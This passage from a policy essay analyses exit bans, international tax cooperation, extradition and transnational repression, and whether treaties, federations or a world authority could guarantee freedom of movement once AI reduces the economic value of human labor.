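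Clark and colleagues' game helps to explain this pattern. In the game, a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen and gains L if she cooperates. If L is 1.5 and she could leave but would rather protest and stay, a government without a ban on leaving gives back what it took and gets 1.5. With a ban, it can ignore her and get 2.5, so the ban is worth 1 to the government. If L is only 0.3, she leaves when there is no ban, and the government gets 1. Keeping her raises that to 1.3, so the ban is worth 0.3.

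If holding one person costs the government k, a ban therefore pays when

k < min(L, 1)

where min(L, 1) is the smaller of L and 1. The table compares an expensive method of control, with k at 0.5, with a cheap digital one, with k at 0.01.

| Citizen | L | Value of a ban | Does it pay at k = 0.5? | At k = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce specialist | 1.5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary worker | 0.3 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
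| Worker whom machines have nearly replaced | 0.05 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| Resident who costs more than she brings in | −0.3 | −0.3 | No | No |

A government gains most from banning the specialist from leaving, because the specialist's threat to leave was the only one in the table that could have made it back down. This is a serious problem for Buchanan's argument that a few people ready to move protect everyone else, because a government that can identify those few can stop them at the border and lose very little by letting others leave.

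### Would governments still hold people they did not need?

If AI did most of the work, L would fall for nearly everyone, and governments would have less reason to keep workers in. But digital controls also lower k, and a government might keep holding people who are worth little to it because doing so costs almost nothing, as the third row of the table shows. Once residents cost more than they bring in, no government would keep them for their work, however cheap the controls became. General restrictions like the Soviet exit visa, which mainly kept workers in, would then probably fade. Draft registers like Russia's would probably fade too if machines replaced the soldiers.

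Garcia-Herrero's objection to China's rules would also lose its force if the government no longer needed engineers. Exit bans hurt the country today partly because they scare off engineers it wants.

States would still have a reason to stop people who know secrets from leaving. An engineer who knows how to break into a data center would be dangerous abroad even if nobody wanted to hire her. But if AI systems did the research, fewer people would have such knowledge, and what they knew would soon be out of date. Secrecy is therefore more likely to justify exit bans for a few officials and technicians than for a whole population.

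Fear of exiles could lead governments to stop many more people from leaving. Emigrants can testify about abuses, lobby for sanctions and organize an opposition, whatever their labor is worth. This fear explains Belarus's passport rule better than economic need does, and probably also the confiscations in Xinjiang, where the government sees millions of people mainly as a security risk. Rulers may also close a border to avoid the embarrassment of a mass departure. But getting rid of critics has advantages too, and governments have both held critics and let them go. Cheap surveillance of exiles' relatives might lead more governments to let critics leave.

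Finally, a government can hold someone because other people care about her. China barred two young Americans, Cynthia and Victor Liu, from leaving for three years while it sought their father, a former bank executive accused of fraud. US officials called the ban coercive. Romania's communist government let more than 200,000 ethnic Germans emigrate in return for payments from West Germany, which were higher for people with degrees. Automation would remove the premium for a degree, but families abroad could still pay to get their relatives out, so a government could still gain from holding people whose work has no economic value.

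## Can states cooperate against exit?

An exit ban stops people at a country's border, but to reach people and money already abroad, a government needs help from other governments, which may profit by refusing. Brennan and Buchanan regarded towns that agree on a common tax as a cartel. Agreements between countries have the weakness of a cartel, because all the countries gain if everyone complies, but each can gain more by cheating.

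### Why tax cartels are hard to hold together

Suppose two countries each have $100 billion in company profits and can tax them at 20 or 25 percent. If only one charges 20 percent, $40 billion of the other's profits move there. The table shows each country's tax revenue in billions of dollars.

| | B charges 25% | B charges 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 25%** | A 25, B 25 | A 15, B 28 |
| **A charges 20%** | A 28, B 15 | A 20, B 20 |

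A collects more by charging 20 percent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each ends up with $20 billion when it could have had $25 billion.

A very small country has even more to gain from undercutting. If companies there report $1 billion in profits, a 25 percent tax raises $250 million, but a 5 percent tax that attracts another $19 billion in profits raises $1 billion. An agreement among large countries will therefore fail unless they can make undercutting unprofitable for small ones.

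### The end of most bank secrecy

The United States got other governments to cooperate by threatening their banks. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 requires foreign banks to report their American customers' balances and income every year or lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. Few banks could afford that, and more than 100 governments agreed to help their banks comply.

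The US taxes its citizens wherever they live, so the IRS also learns about the Dubai bank account of an American who lives in Dubai, unless she gives up her citizenship. The number of people doing so rose from under 1,000 in 2009 to more than 5,000 in 2016. Many were not rich, and some had lost accounts because foreign banks found American customers too much trouble.

In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, a similar system for other countries, which more than 100 jurisdictions now use. If a French resident opens an account in Singapore, the bank reports it to Singapore's tax office, which sends the information to France. Reports go to the country where the customer lives, regardless of citizenship. The United States never joined, and it gives other countries less information under FATCA than it receives.

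Researchers have measured the effects by tracking how much the residents of each country keep in banks in other countries. They compare the change in deposits after two countries start exchanging information with the change between countries that have not. A 2019 OECD working paper by Pierce O'Reilly and colleagues found that automatic exchange reduced foreigners' deposits in international financial centers by an average of 22 percent. A 2020 study by Elisa Casi and colleagues found a smaller drop, of somewhat more than a tenth. Earlier treaties, which gave governments information only when they asked about a particular suspect, had mostly led depositors to move their money to havens that had signed fewer of them.

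Some of the money went to places the new system does not cover. Casi and colleagues found that deposits rose in the United States, which did the most to break bank secrecy elsewhere but may have gained from staying outside the common system. The system does not cover property either, and Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry estimated from British property records that about a quarter of the money that left havens went into real estate.

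Even so, the EU Tax Observatory's 2023 report on tax evasion found that the share of household wealth in tax havens that escaped tax had fallen over a decade from nearly all of it to about a quarter. The total held there was still equal to about 10 percent of world output, as it had been a decade earlier. The one-quarter figure is rough, because it depends on assumptions about how much of this wealth owners declare. Together the studies show that states can cooperate against hidden wealth even when a few stay out.

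Cryptocurrency is a newer gap. In January 2026, nearly 50 jurisdictions began requiring crypto exchanges to collect information on their customers, and they plan to share it for the first time in 2027. People who hold their own keys will escape this reporting.

People can also change which country receives the reports. Dominika Langenmayr and Lennard Zyska found that deposits in tax havens increased after countries began selling citizenship, which suggests that some buyers used their new passports to mislead banks about where they lived.

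Malta sold citizenship for €600,000 to €750,000, plus smaller costs. Malta kept the money, but buyers gained the right to live in any EU country. On April 29, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the program broke EU law because it made citizenship a commercial transaction and undermined trust between member states. Malta then ended the sales. The ruling stopped one country from profiting at the others' expense, but it also closed a way out for wealthy people from repressive countries. The ruling did not ban the sale of residence permits.

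### A minimum tax on multinationals

FATCA punishes banks that do not cooperate. The 15 percent global minimum tax instead lets one country collect tax that another does not. It applies to companies with annual revenue above €750 million.

Suppose a company's subsidiary in a low-tax country earns €100 million and pays €5 million in tax. It spends €20 million on wages and owns equipment worth €50 million. The rules exempt a small return on such real activity, which will be 5 percent of wages and equipment once a transition period ends in 2033, or €3.5 million here. If P is the profit, r the tax rate already paid and c the exempt amount, the company owes a top-up of

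(15% − r) · (P − c)

which comes to 10 percent of €96.5 million, or €9.65 million. The low-tax country has the first right to collect it. If it doesn't, the country of the parent company can, and after that other countries where the company operates. A haven that declines the money therefore saves the company nothing and enriches another treasury.

Havens have responded as this reasoning predicts. The effective tax rate of CIBC Caribbean, a bank that operates in the Bahamas and Barbados, rose from 8.9 to 18.7 percent (Jamaica Observer, 2025). Ireland expects €5 billion from the top-up tax in 2027 (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026), the law professor Speck quotes Guernsey's treasury lead as saying that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving the island because of the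 increase. Speck also asks whether havens will compete through incentives and lax regulation instead.

The OECD study *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compared companies just above the revenue threshold with companies just below it, and found little sign that the tax reduced investment or employment in its first year. Thomas reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the tax had raised an estimated €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue. In a separate model of the longer-run effects, the OECD (2026) estimates that the tax will reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 percent.

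Michel (2026) points out in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* that the revenue was only about a third of what the OECD had forecast in 2023. Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, also argues that one year is too short to reveal damage to investment, and that countries could have taxed their own companies' foreign profits without an agreement. The point about investment is fair. The last argument is stronger for the United States than for Denmark, whose companies might move their headquarters if Denmark alone taxed their foreign profits. Letting other countries collect the top-up gives those companies less reason to move.

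### The exception for American companies

The United States already had its own minimum tax on foreign profits and objected to other countries topping it up. Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did so, but dropped it after the G7 countries agreed to an exemption in June 2025. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) explains that, for fiscal years starting in 2026 or later, other governments can no longer collect top-ups on profits an American company earns outside their borders. They can still charge a top-up on profits earned within their borders. The United States is the only country that qualifies for the exemption, according to Taxmann's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax Package*.

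The American tax is weaker in one important way, because it pools a company's foreign profits. Suppose an American company earns $100 million in a haven with no tax and another $100 million in Germany, where it pays 30 percent. Its German taxes are enough to cancel the US tax on both profits. Under the international rules, which treat each country separately, the company would owe nearly $15 million on the haven profits. The haven can still collect that money itself, but if it doesn't, the money no longer goes to another government.

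In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges consider the deal better than abandoning the tax. Michel thinks the exemption costs little because American companies were already paying more than others. Either way, the United States, as the largest economy, negotiated its own terms, which small countries could not have done.

This matters for AI because many leading AI companies are American. If such a company sells AI services to French firms, books the profit in the United States and pays 15 percent there, France cannot collect a top-up tax. The minimum tax keeps profits from going untaxed, but it does not direct money to the countries where people lose their jobs.

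### Billionaires and the UN tax convention

In 2024 the economist Gabriel Zucman proposed a similar minimum for individuals in a report for Brazil's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Billionaires would pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. Someone with $10 billion who paid $30 million in income tax would owe another $170 million. Zucman estimated that the tax would affect about 3,000 people and raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year. In case some countries stayed out, he suggested stronger exit taxes and letting participating countries collect the tax that others did not.

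G20 leaders agreed in 2024 to cooperate on taxing the very rich but did not commit to a rate. France's lower house approved such a tax at the national level in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it that June.

The talks have since moved to a UN tax convention, which many poorer countries prefer to the OECD's rules. Under the draft discussed in August 2026, governments would only "explore coordinated approaches" to taxing the wealthy. Zambia, speaking for African states, asked to replace "explore" with "adopt," according to the *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026) by Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens. Belgium and more than ten other countries wanted a separate article protecting national sovereignty. The draft would also let countries tax profits partly based on where customers and users are, which could let France tax some American AI profits. Sweden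 and Switzerland preferred to emphasize where economic activity takes place.

The revised November draft of the UN tax convention left several of the most important questions open (Center for Economic and Social Rights, *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*). Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until December 10 and will hold three more sessions in 2027 before the text goes to the General Assembly that September (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). The draft article on harmful tax practices does not require countries to end them or avoid new ones (Tax Justice Network 2025, *UN tax convention*). The United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025. Without the United States or a duty to stop undercutting other countries' taxes, the convention would do little to hold a cartel of states together.

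### Cooperation against people

Governments also help one another catch suspects. Under extradition treaties, one country hands a suspect over to another for trial, usually only if the act is a crime in both. Most treaties make an exception for political offenses such as treason, and many used to protect tax evaders too. The European Convention on Extradition of 1957 barred extradition for political offenses and allowed it for tax offenses only where governments had specifically agreed. A 1978 protocol ended the special treatment of tax offenses but kept the political exception, so states can pursue tax evaders across borders without handing over dissidents.

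A government can try to get around the exception by charging a critic with an ordinary crime. EU members have also dropped the exception among themselves, although their courts can still refuse some requests. In 2018 a German court refused to send the Catalan leader Carles Puigdemont to Spain for rebellion but agreed to send him for misusing public money. Spain withdrew the request because it could have tried him only on the lesser charge if Germany had sent him on those terms.

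Interpol links the police forces of 196 countries and circulates red notices, which are requests to find and arrest suspects. Its constitution forbids political cases, but its staff cannot always recognize them. In July 2021 Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur engineer, on a red notice that China had requested. Morocco held him for more than three years, even though Interpol canceled the notice within weeks.

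Other governments act without any agreement. Freedom House, a democracy research group, counted 1,219 physical attacks, detentions, deportations and similar acts by 48 governments against exiles between 2014 and 2024. The host country's authorities helped in many of these cases. Threats to relatives are harder to count. In 2025 Hong Kong police arrested the father of Anna Kwok, an exiled activist, and accused him of trying to handle her money.

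### Which agreements leave room to escape?

Supporters of tax cooperation want to protect the revenue that many people would live on if AI ended most wages. Brennan and Buchanan's followers fear that the same cooperation would remove the last limit on what governments can take.

A low minimum tax largely avoids this conflict. Suppose a company can move $100 in profit to a country with no tax. If its own country charges 20 percent, a 15 percent worldwide minimum reduces the gain from moving from $20 to $5. If its own country charges 60 percent, the gain falls only from $60 to $45. The minimum therefore removes most of the pressure on a moderate government to cut taxes, but only a quarter of the pressure on a greedy one. However, governments could use the same rules to enforce a 50 percent minimum, which would protect the greedy government too, since moving would then save only $10.

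Agreements that affect people need a different test, which is whether they help a government reach someone it is persecuting.

| Measure | Does it protect public revenue? | Does it make persecution harder to escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum tax on multinationals | Yes | No |
| Minimum tax on billionaires | Yes, if enough countries join | Slightly, for billionaires |
| Bank reports to the country of residence | Yes | Yes, before a person leaves |
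| Bank reports to the country of citizenship | Yes | Yes, even after she leaves |
| Ban on selling citizenship | A little | Yes, for people who could afford it |
| Extradition for tax crimes | Yes | Only if courts miss false charges |
| Political red notices and threats to relatives | No | Yes |

Reporting by residence is much safer than reporting by citizenship. If a Chinese critic moves to Canada and pays tax there, banks report her accounts to Canada. If China copied the American system of reporting by citizenship and other countries cooperated, Beijing would receive the reports instead. Residence-based reporting still endangers someone who is quietly saving abroad before escaping. Governments can reduce that risk by refusing to share information with states likely to misuse it, as Switzerland did with Russia in 2022.

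Governments could strengthen tax cooperation while restricting the help they give one another in catching critics, because tax cooperation does not require that help. It is less certain that they will, because a government that depends on trade with China may find it costly to refuse a Chinese request. Governments may also have limited time to agree on taxes if Trammell and Patel are right that automation could create havens too large to sanction.

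## Can a federation or a global order guarantee exit?

A government that refuses to help another catch its critics can still refuse to admit those critics, and international law allows this. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country and to return to their own. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes the right to leave binding on states that have ratified the Covenant, with exceptions for national security, public order and a few other interests. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

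Neither document gives anyone the right to enter a country other than their own. Hanke and Heine (2015) conclude in *Migration and Systems Competition* that international law gives foreigners almost no right of admission. The 1951 Refugee Convention stops states from returning refugees to persecution, but it does not help someone who merely dislikes her government or has lost her income. Bauböck (2006) compares countries to rooms connected by double doors in *Free movement and the asymmetry between exit and entry*. The guard in your room has to give you the key to your side of each door, but the guards in the other rooms can keep their side locked.

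### Does a right to leave require a right to enter?

Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, argues that people with a right to leave must also have somewhere to go. He starts from the idea that it is bad for some people to hold power over others, as officials do over citizens. Democracy reduces this inequality, but even in a good democracy a minister has far more power than a voter. The inequality matters less if people can leave, just as a bad marriage is less of a trap where divorce is legal and affordable. People can leave only if another country will take them, so Sharp concludes that everyone needs an offer from at least one decent country, not just from one like North Korea.

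Sharp also argues that other countries should accept the burden of admitting people who leave, because a country that turns them back at its border helps to keep them under the government they were trying to leave. He compares this to American slavery, in which a slaveholder's power depended partly on slave catchers returning people who had escaped. No single country would have to admit everyone, but countries together would owe people a system that shared newcomers out fairly.

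The philosopher Christopher Wellman rejects arguments of this kind by comparing emigration to marriage. A right to marry is only a right to marry someone who is willing, and Wellman thinks a right to leave likewise gives nobody a claim on an unwilling host. Phillip Cole replies that people can live comfortably without a spouse but not securely without the protection of some state, according to *Debating the Ethics of Immigration*, Blake's review of the book Cole wrote with Wellman.

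Bauböck raises the harder problem of mass migration between democracies. Suppose half the people of one democracy moved to another within a few years and became the majority there. Those who stayed behind might be poorer, but they could still govern themselves. The receiving country would have to either deny the newcomers a vote or let them outvote the existing residents. Bauböck therefore thinks states may limit immigration more than emigration, though he agrees with Sharp that people need real opportunities to enter somewhere. His objection concerns how many people one country should have to admit and how quickly, so it is much weaker against a system that spreads newcomers among many countries.

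Most of Sharp's argument would still hold if human labor lost its economic value, because it is more about escaping bad governments than disciplining them. Someone whose labor is worth nothing has as much reason as anyone else to escape. But Sharp also observes that immigrants often benefit the countries that admit them, and this would rarely be true of people who could neither work nor bring money.

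### How American courts opened state borders

An American can move from Ohio to Indiana without Indiana's permission. The courts took more than a century to establish everything this freedom now includes.

In 1865 Nevada began charging $1 for every person who left the state by railroad or stagecoach, and arrested a stage company's agent who refused to pay. In *Crandall v. State of Nevada* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that states could not tax people for leaving or passing through. The judges reasoned that although most travelers could afford a dollar, a state that could charge one dollar could charge a thousand. They also argued that during the Civil War, the federal government could not have afforded to move its armies through Tennessee if the state had taxed railroad passengers as heavily as its people wished.

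States still found ways to hold on to workers. In 1900 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Georgia tax of $500 per county on agents who hired people for jobs outside the state, which made it harder for Black laborers to leave.

Other states tried to keep poor people out. In 1936 the Los Angeles police posted officers at California's borders to turn back migrants without money. California also made it a crime to bring a poor nonresident into the state, and convicted a man named Edwards for fetching his wife's unemployed brother from Texas. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Edwards v. California (1941)* (2006) explains that a unanimous Supreme Court struck down the law because it obstructed commerce between states. Four justices preferred to rely on people's right to move freely, which one of them, Robert Jackson, considered a right of US citizenship, according to the Robert H. Jackson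 Center's *Concurring Opinion Edwards v. California*. Jackson's reasoning would protect people better than the commerce argument if their work lost its value, because citizenship does not depend on what a person adds to the economy.

A poor person who can enter a state may still be unable to live there without help. In *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court barred states from making newcomers wait a year for welfare. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), it barred Alaska from basing residents' dividend payments on how long they had lived there. The Court feared that a state with this power could ration other services in the same way and divide its citizens into permanent classes.

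*Saenz v. Roe* (1999) struck down a milder rule, under which California paid families in their first year there no more welfare than their previous state had paid. A family of three from Louisiana would have received $190 a month instead of $641. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that new residents have a right to the same treatment as other citizens of the state, and that Congress, which had approved such rules, could not authorize states to violate that right. The two dissenting justices pointed out that state universities may charge newcomers higher tuition for a year, and saw no real difference between a tuition subsidy and a welfare payment.

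California expected its rule to save only $10.9 million a year out of $2.9 billion, and the trial judge found that welfare levels had little effect on where poor people chose to live. Much larger payments could have a much larger effect. Suppose two states have a million residents each, and AI profits let one pay each resident $40,000 a year and the other $10,000. If each state's total budget for payments stayed the same and people moved until the payments were equal, 600,000 would leave the poorer state and everyone would get $25,000.

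The richer state's original residents would each have lost $15,000. Their government could not pay newcomers less, so it would have reason to restrict new housing or spend the money on something else. A national payment would remove this problem, since people would get the same amount wherever they lived. Hanke and Heine discuss centralizing welfare for a similar reason, but warn that it works only if incomes don't differ much between member jurisdictions.

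### The European Union's conditions for people without jobs

Citizens of EU countries can live in any other member country, but the right is weaker for people who do not work. The 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community provided for the free movement of workers. Directive 2004/38 now lets any EU citizen stay in another member country for three months. After that, a person who is neither working nor looking for work generally needs health insurance and enough money to support herself. These conditions end after five years of legal residence.

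Elisabeta Dano, a Romanian citizen, lived in Leipzig with her young son and was not looking for a job. Germany refused her a basic welfare benefit, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could. Hanke and Heine explain that member states may refuse such benefits to people who have no right of residence under the directive.

The EU does make many other benefits portable. Under Regulation 883/2004, someone who has worked in Spain and France can count her years in both toward a pension and collect it in Portugal. The regulation covers benefits for particular needs, such as old age, illness and unemployment, so it might not cover an income that a government paid to every resident.

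Suppose two Spaniards each receive €24,000 a year and want to move to the Netherlands. One gets the money from shares and can prove she could support herself there. The other gets it from the Spanish government because she lives in Spain, and would lose it by moving. If AI ended most work, free movement in the EU might mainly protect pensioners and people with property, unless the EU changed its rules. The American right to move between states would still cover every citizen.

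### China's household registers

People in China can also move within the country, but many public services depend on where the government has registered their household. Regulations issued in 1958 required villagers to get permission before moving to a city, and cities rationed food to registered residents. From the 1980s the government let villagers work in city factories, usually without changing their registration.

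China's 2020 census counted about 376 million people living away from the place where they were registered. Many of them have trouble getting their children into local public schools, and the children often have to return to their home province for the university entrance exam. Until 2003 the police could detain migrants without the right papers and send them home. The government abolished that system after Sun Zhigang, a young graphic designer, died in custody in Guangzhou and newspapers reported that he had been beaten.

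Since 2014 the Chinese government has made it much easier to register as a resident of a smaller city, but Beijing and Shanghai still select newcomers by criteria such as education and steady employment. Villagers could move to cities mainly because factories needed workers. If machines did the factory work, city governments could use the registration system to deny support to people they no longer needed.

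### What made the guarantees work

Free movement in the United States and the EU relies on a court that can overrule member states, a shared citizenship, open internal borders, and a central authority with its own reasons to enforce the right. Mainland China also has a single citizenship, and travelers between provinces face few routine checks. But its central government created the household registration system, and no independent court can strike it down.

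Open borders make the right to move much easier to use. A family that drives from Ohio to Indiana meets no official who could turn it back, so it doesn't have to sue for admission. Several EU countries have repeatedly brought back border checks since 2015, but they still have to admit one another's citizens.

The central authority's reasons for protecting free movement may be the least secure of these supports. The US government needed to move soldiers across the states, and European governments wanted a common labor market. Automated armies and factories would weaken both reasons. A central authority would still want goods to move freely, but that doesn't require borders to be open to people.

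### Five requirements for a global guarantee

A worldwide guarantee would need a right to leave, a duty to admit, an income that people could take with them, enough decent places to live, and an enforcer.

Governments would probably find it easiest to agree on the right to leave. Most already accept it on paper, and those that needed fewer workers would have less reason to stop people from leaving. Compliance would be hard to monitor, because governments can keep exit bans secret. A treaty could require them to notify everyone they bar from leaving and let an international judge review each case. Governments that use secret bans against critics would be the least likely to sign it.

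A duty to admit would be much harder to agree on. Freedom House's 2025 report rated 85 countries as free, with about a fifth of the world's people living in them. If 1 percent of everyone else moved to those countries each year, the free countries would have to admit about 66 million people a year, or 4 percent of their population. At that rate, a country of 10 million would receive 400,000 people a year. Leaving aside births and deaths, newcomers would equal its original population after 25 years, which is the problem Bauböck describes.

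Even the EU, with a court and a shared citizenship, could not enforce a much smaller duty. In 2015 its members decided by majority vote to move up to 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member countries within two years. They moved about 35,000. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic refused to do their part, and the Court of Justice ruled against them only in 2020, after the program had ended. Under asylum rules adopted in 2024, a member can pay €20,000 for each person it does not take.

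Portable incomes would make admission cheaper for the host. Suppose every country spends $12,000 a year on services for each resident and taxes spending at 25 percent. A newcomer who brings $30,000 a year and spends it all pays $7,500 in tax, so she costs her host a net $4,500 a year. Her old country saves the same $4,500 when she leaves, even though it still pays her income. The old country could send that money to the host and be no worse off than if she had stayed.

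This would work between friendly countries with similar costs, but a government that wanted to punish an exile could stop paying. A world fund could pay her instead. At present, giving $1,000 a year to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost about 7 percent of world output, and nobody could live on that in a rich country. If AI made the world ten times richer, the same share of output would provide $10,000 each.

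The fourth requirement is enough decent countries that differ from one another, since a person gains little by moving between governments that mistreat people in the same way. A treaty can't create such countries by decree, but it could help small ones survive by guaranteeing their borders and their access to computing power, though the countries that make AI chips would have to agree.

### Who would restrain the enforcer?

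The fifth requirement creates the central difficulty. An enforcer strong enough to make governments open their borders could also mistreat people, and no one can leave an authority that covers the whole world. Nozick left the design of his central authority open, Kukathas wanted his to do very little, and Alexander gave his an army. None of them fully explained how people would stop such an authority from abusing its power. Sharp thinks this gives some reason to prefer many states to a world state, though he accepts that a world state's benefits might be greater.

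American history shows that a guarantor can violate the rights it is supposed to protect. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not keep out poor Americans. The next year the federal government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them US citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. Moving to another state did not restore their right to live in California, and in 1944 the same court upheld the order that excluded them. Through voice, victims eventually won redress. In 1988, after years of campaigning, Congress apologized and approved payments of $20,000 to each survivor. The payments began in 1990, but many of the victims had died by then.

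A world authority would need stronger restraints than a national government, because nobody could escape it by moving to another country. People could elect an assembly to supervise it, but one voter among billions would have almost no influence without an organization. National governments could act as those organizations if the authority depended on them. For example, the authority could run a court but have no army, taxes or large computing centers of its own, so it could act only when member governments supplied the means. An authority with its own automated army and income would not need those governments, just as a government funded by AI profits might not need its citizens.

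Dividing a guarantor's powers also makes it slower to help. Suppose five groups of countries control the means of enforcement, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of supporting a justified rescue and a 20 percent chance of supporting an abuse.

| Groups that must agree | Chance that a justified rescue goes ahead | Chance that an abuse goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | More than 99% | 67% |
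| Any three | 94% | 6% |
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring three of the five groups to agree works fairly well here, but only because the groups judge independently. If they all relied on the same AI supplier or feared the same powerful country, they might approve the same abuse.

Members could also set the authority to expire after 20 years unless most of them renewed it. This would let the members get rid of it together, although no individual could leave it. The rule would fail if the authority already had the means to ignore its expiry.

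### A treaty, a federation or a world authority

The choice of institution involves the same trade-off between enforcing exit and leaving people a way to escape the enforcer.

| | Treaty | Federation | Minimal world authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces free movement? | Other governments, through sanctions | Federal courts and officials | A world court, with force supplied by members |
| Who has a right to enter? | People covered by each country's promises | Citizens of the federation | Everyone, under quotas |
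| Can a member government withdraw? | Usually | Rarely, or at a high cost | No |
| Can a person escape the enforcer? | Yes, if a country outside the treaty admits her | Yes, if another country admits her | No |

A treaty is the safest of these arrangements but protects exit the least. The threat of lost trade seems to have ended the Soviet tax on educated emigrants, but it could not keep emigration open. A federation protects movement much better, though only for its own citizens, and countries seldom give up enough power to form one. A minimal world authority could protect everyone, but it would need the consent of governments that now hold people in or keep them out.

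The most realistic step is probably to expand areas of free movement among independent states, as Bauböck recommends. A group of democracies could admit one another's citizens and let people keep their public incomes when they move between member states. People could still leave the group altogether. But those who most needed to escape would mostly live outside it and would depend on its refugee policy.

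### Should member states be free to leave?

A union that protects people's freedom to leave may still have reason to restrict exit by member governments. As Sam points out, international law gives territories far less freedom to leave than it gives individuals. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar, 2006) argues that an easy way out can leave every member worse off.

In her model, all the governments gain when each keeps the union's rules, but each would rather break them a little while the others comply. They can't observe one another's conduct perfectly, so they retaliate when things go badly enough to suggest that someone is cheating. Retaliation hurts everyone, and a government that could do tolerably well on its own would leave rather than endure it. To keep that government in, the members have to make the punishment milder, which leads to more cheating.

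Suppose a union has three governments, and each unit that one contributes is worth 0.7 to every member. If each contributes a share 1 − x of one unit and keeps x for itself, each receives

0.7 · 3 · (1 − x) + x

In Bednar's basic model, halving the punishment doubles x. If a severe punishment keeps x to one-ninth, each government receives 1.98. If the punishment has to be half as severe, x rises to two-ninths and each receives 1.86, not counting losses from the punishments.

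| How well a government could do alone | What happens to the union |
|---|---|
| Worse than being in the union during a punishment | Nothing changes |
| Slightly better than that | The union survives with milder punishments, and everyone loses |
| Better still, but worse than in a thriving union | The union fails, and everyone loses |
| Better than in a thriving union | The members separate and gain |

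Bednar concludes that when a union is worth having, its members should make leaving as hard as they can. This applies well to free movement, because a government might otherwise accept newcomers in good years and leave when an unusually large number arrived. If the other members expected this, they would be less willing to admit its citizens.

Britain's departure from the EU shows how a member government's exit can make it harder for its citizens to move abroad. After 2020, British citizens, including the 48 percent of voters who had wanted to stay, no longer had an automatic right to live and work in any member country except Ireland.

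But Bednar's model treats all members as alike and does not consider a union that becomes oppressive. A government that could never withdraw could not protect its people from such a union. This danger is greatest with a world authority, because people would have nowhere else to go.

A union could instead let governments leave slowly while protecting the people who live under them. Britain and the EU partly did this by letting people who had moved between them before the end of 2020 keep the right to stay. A global agreement could go further by requiring the remaining members to admit anyone from a departing country for five years. It would also need to protect those people's incomes, and they would have to leave before their own government closed the border.
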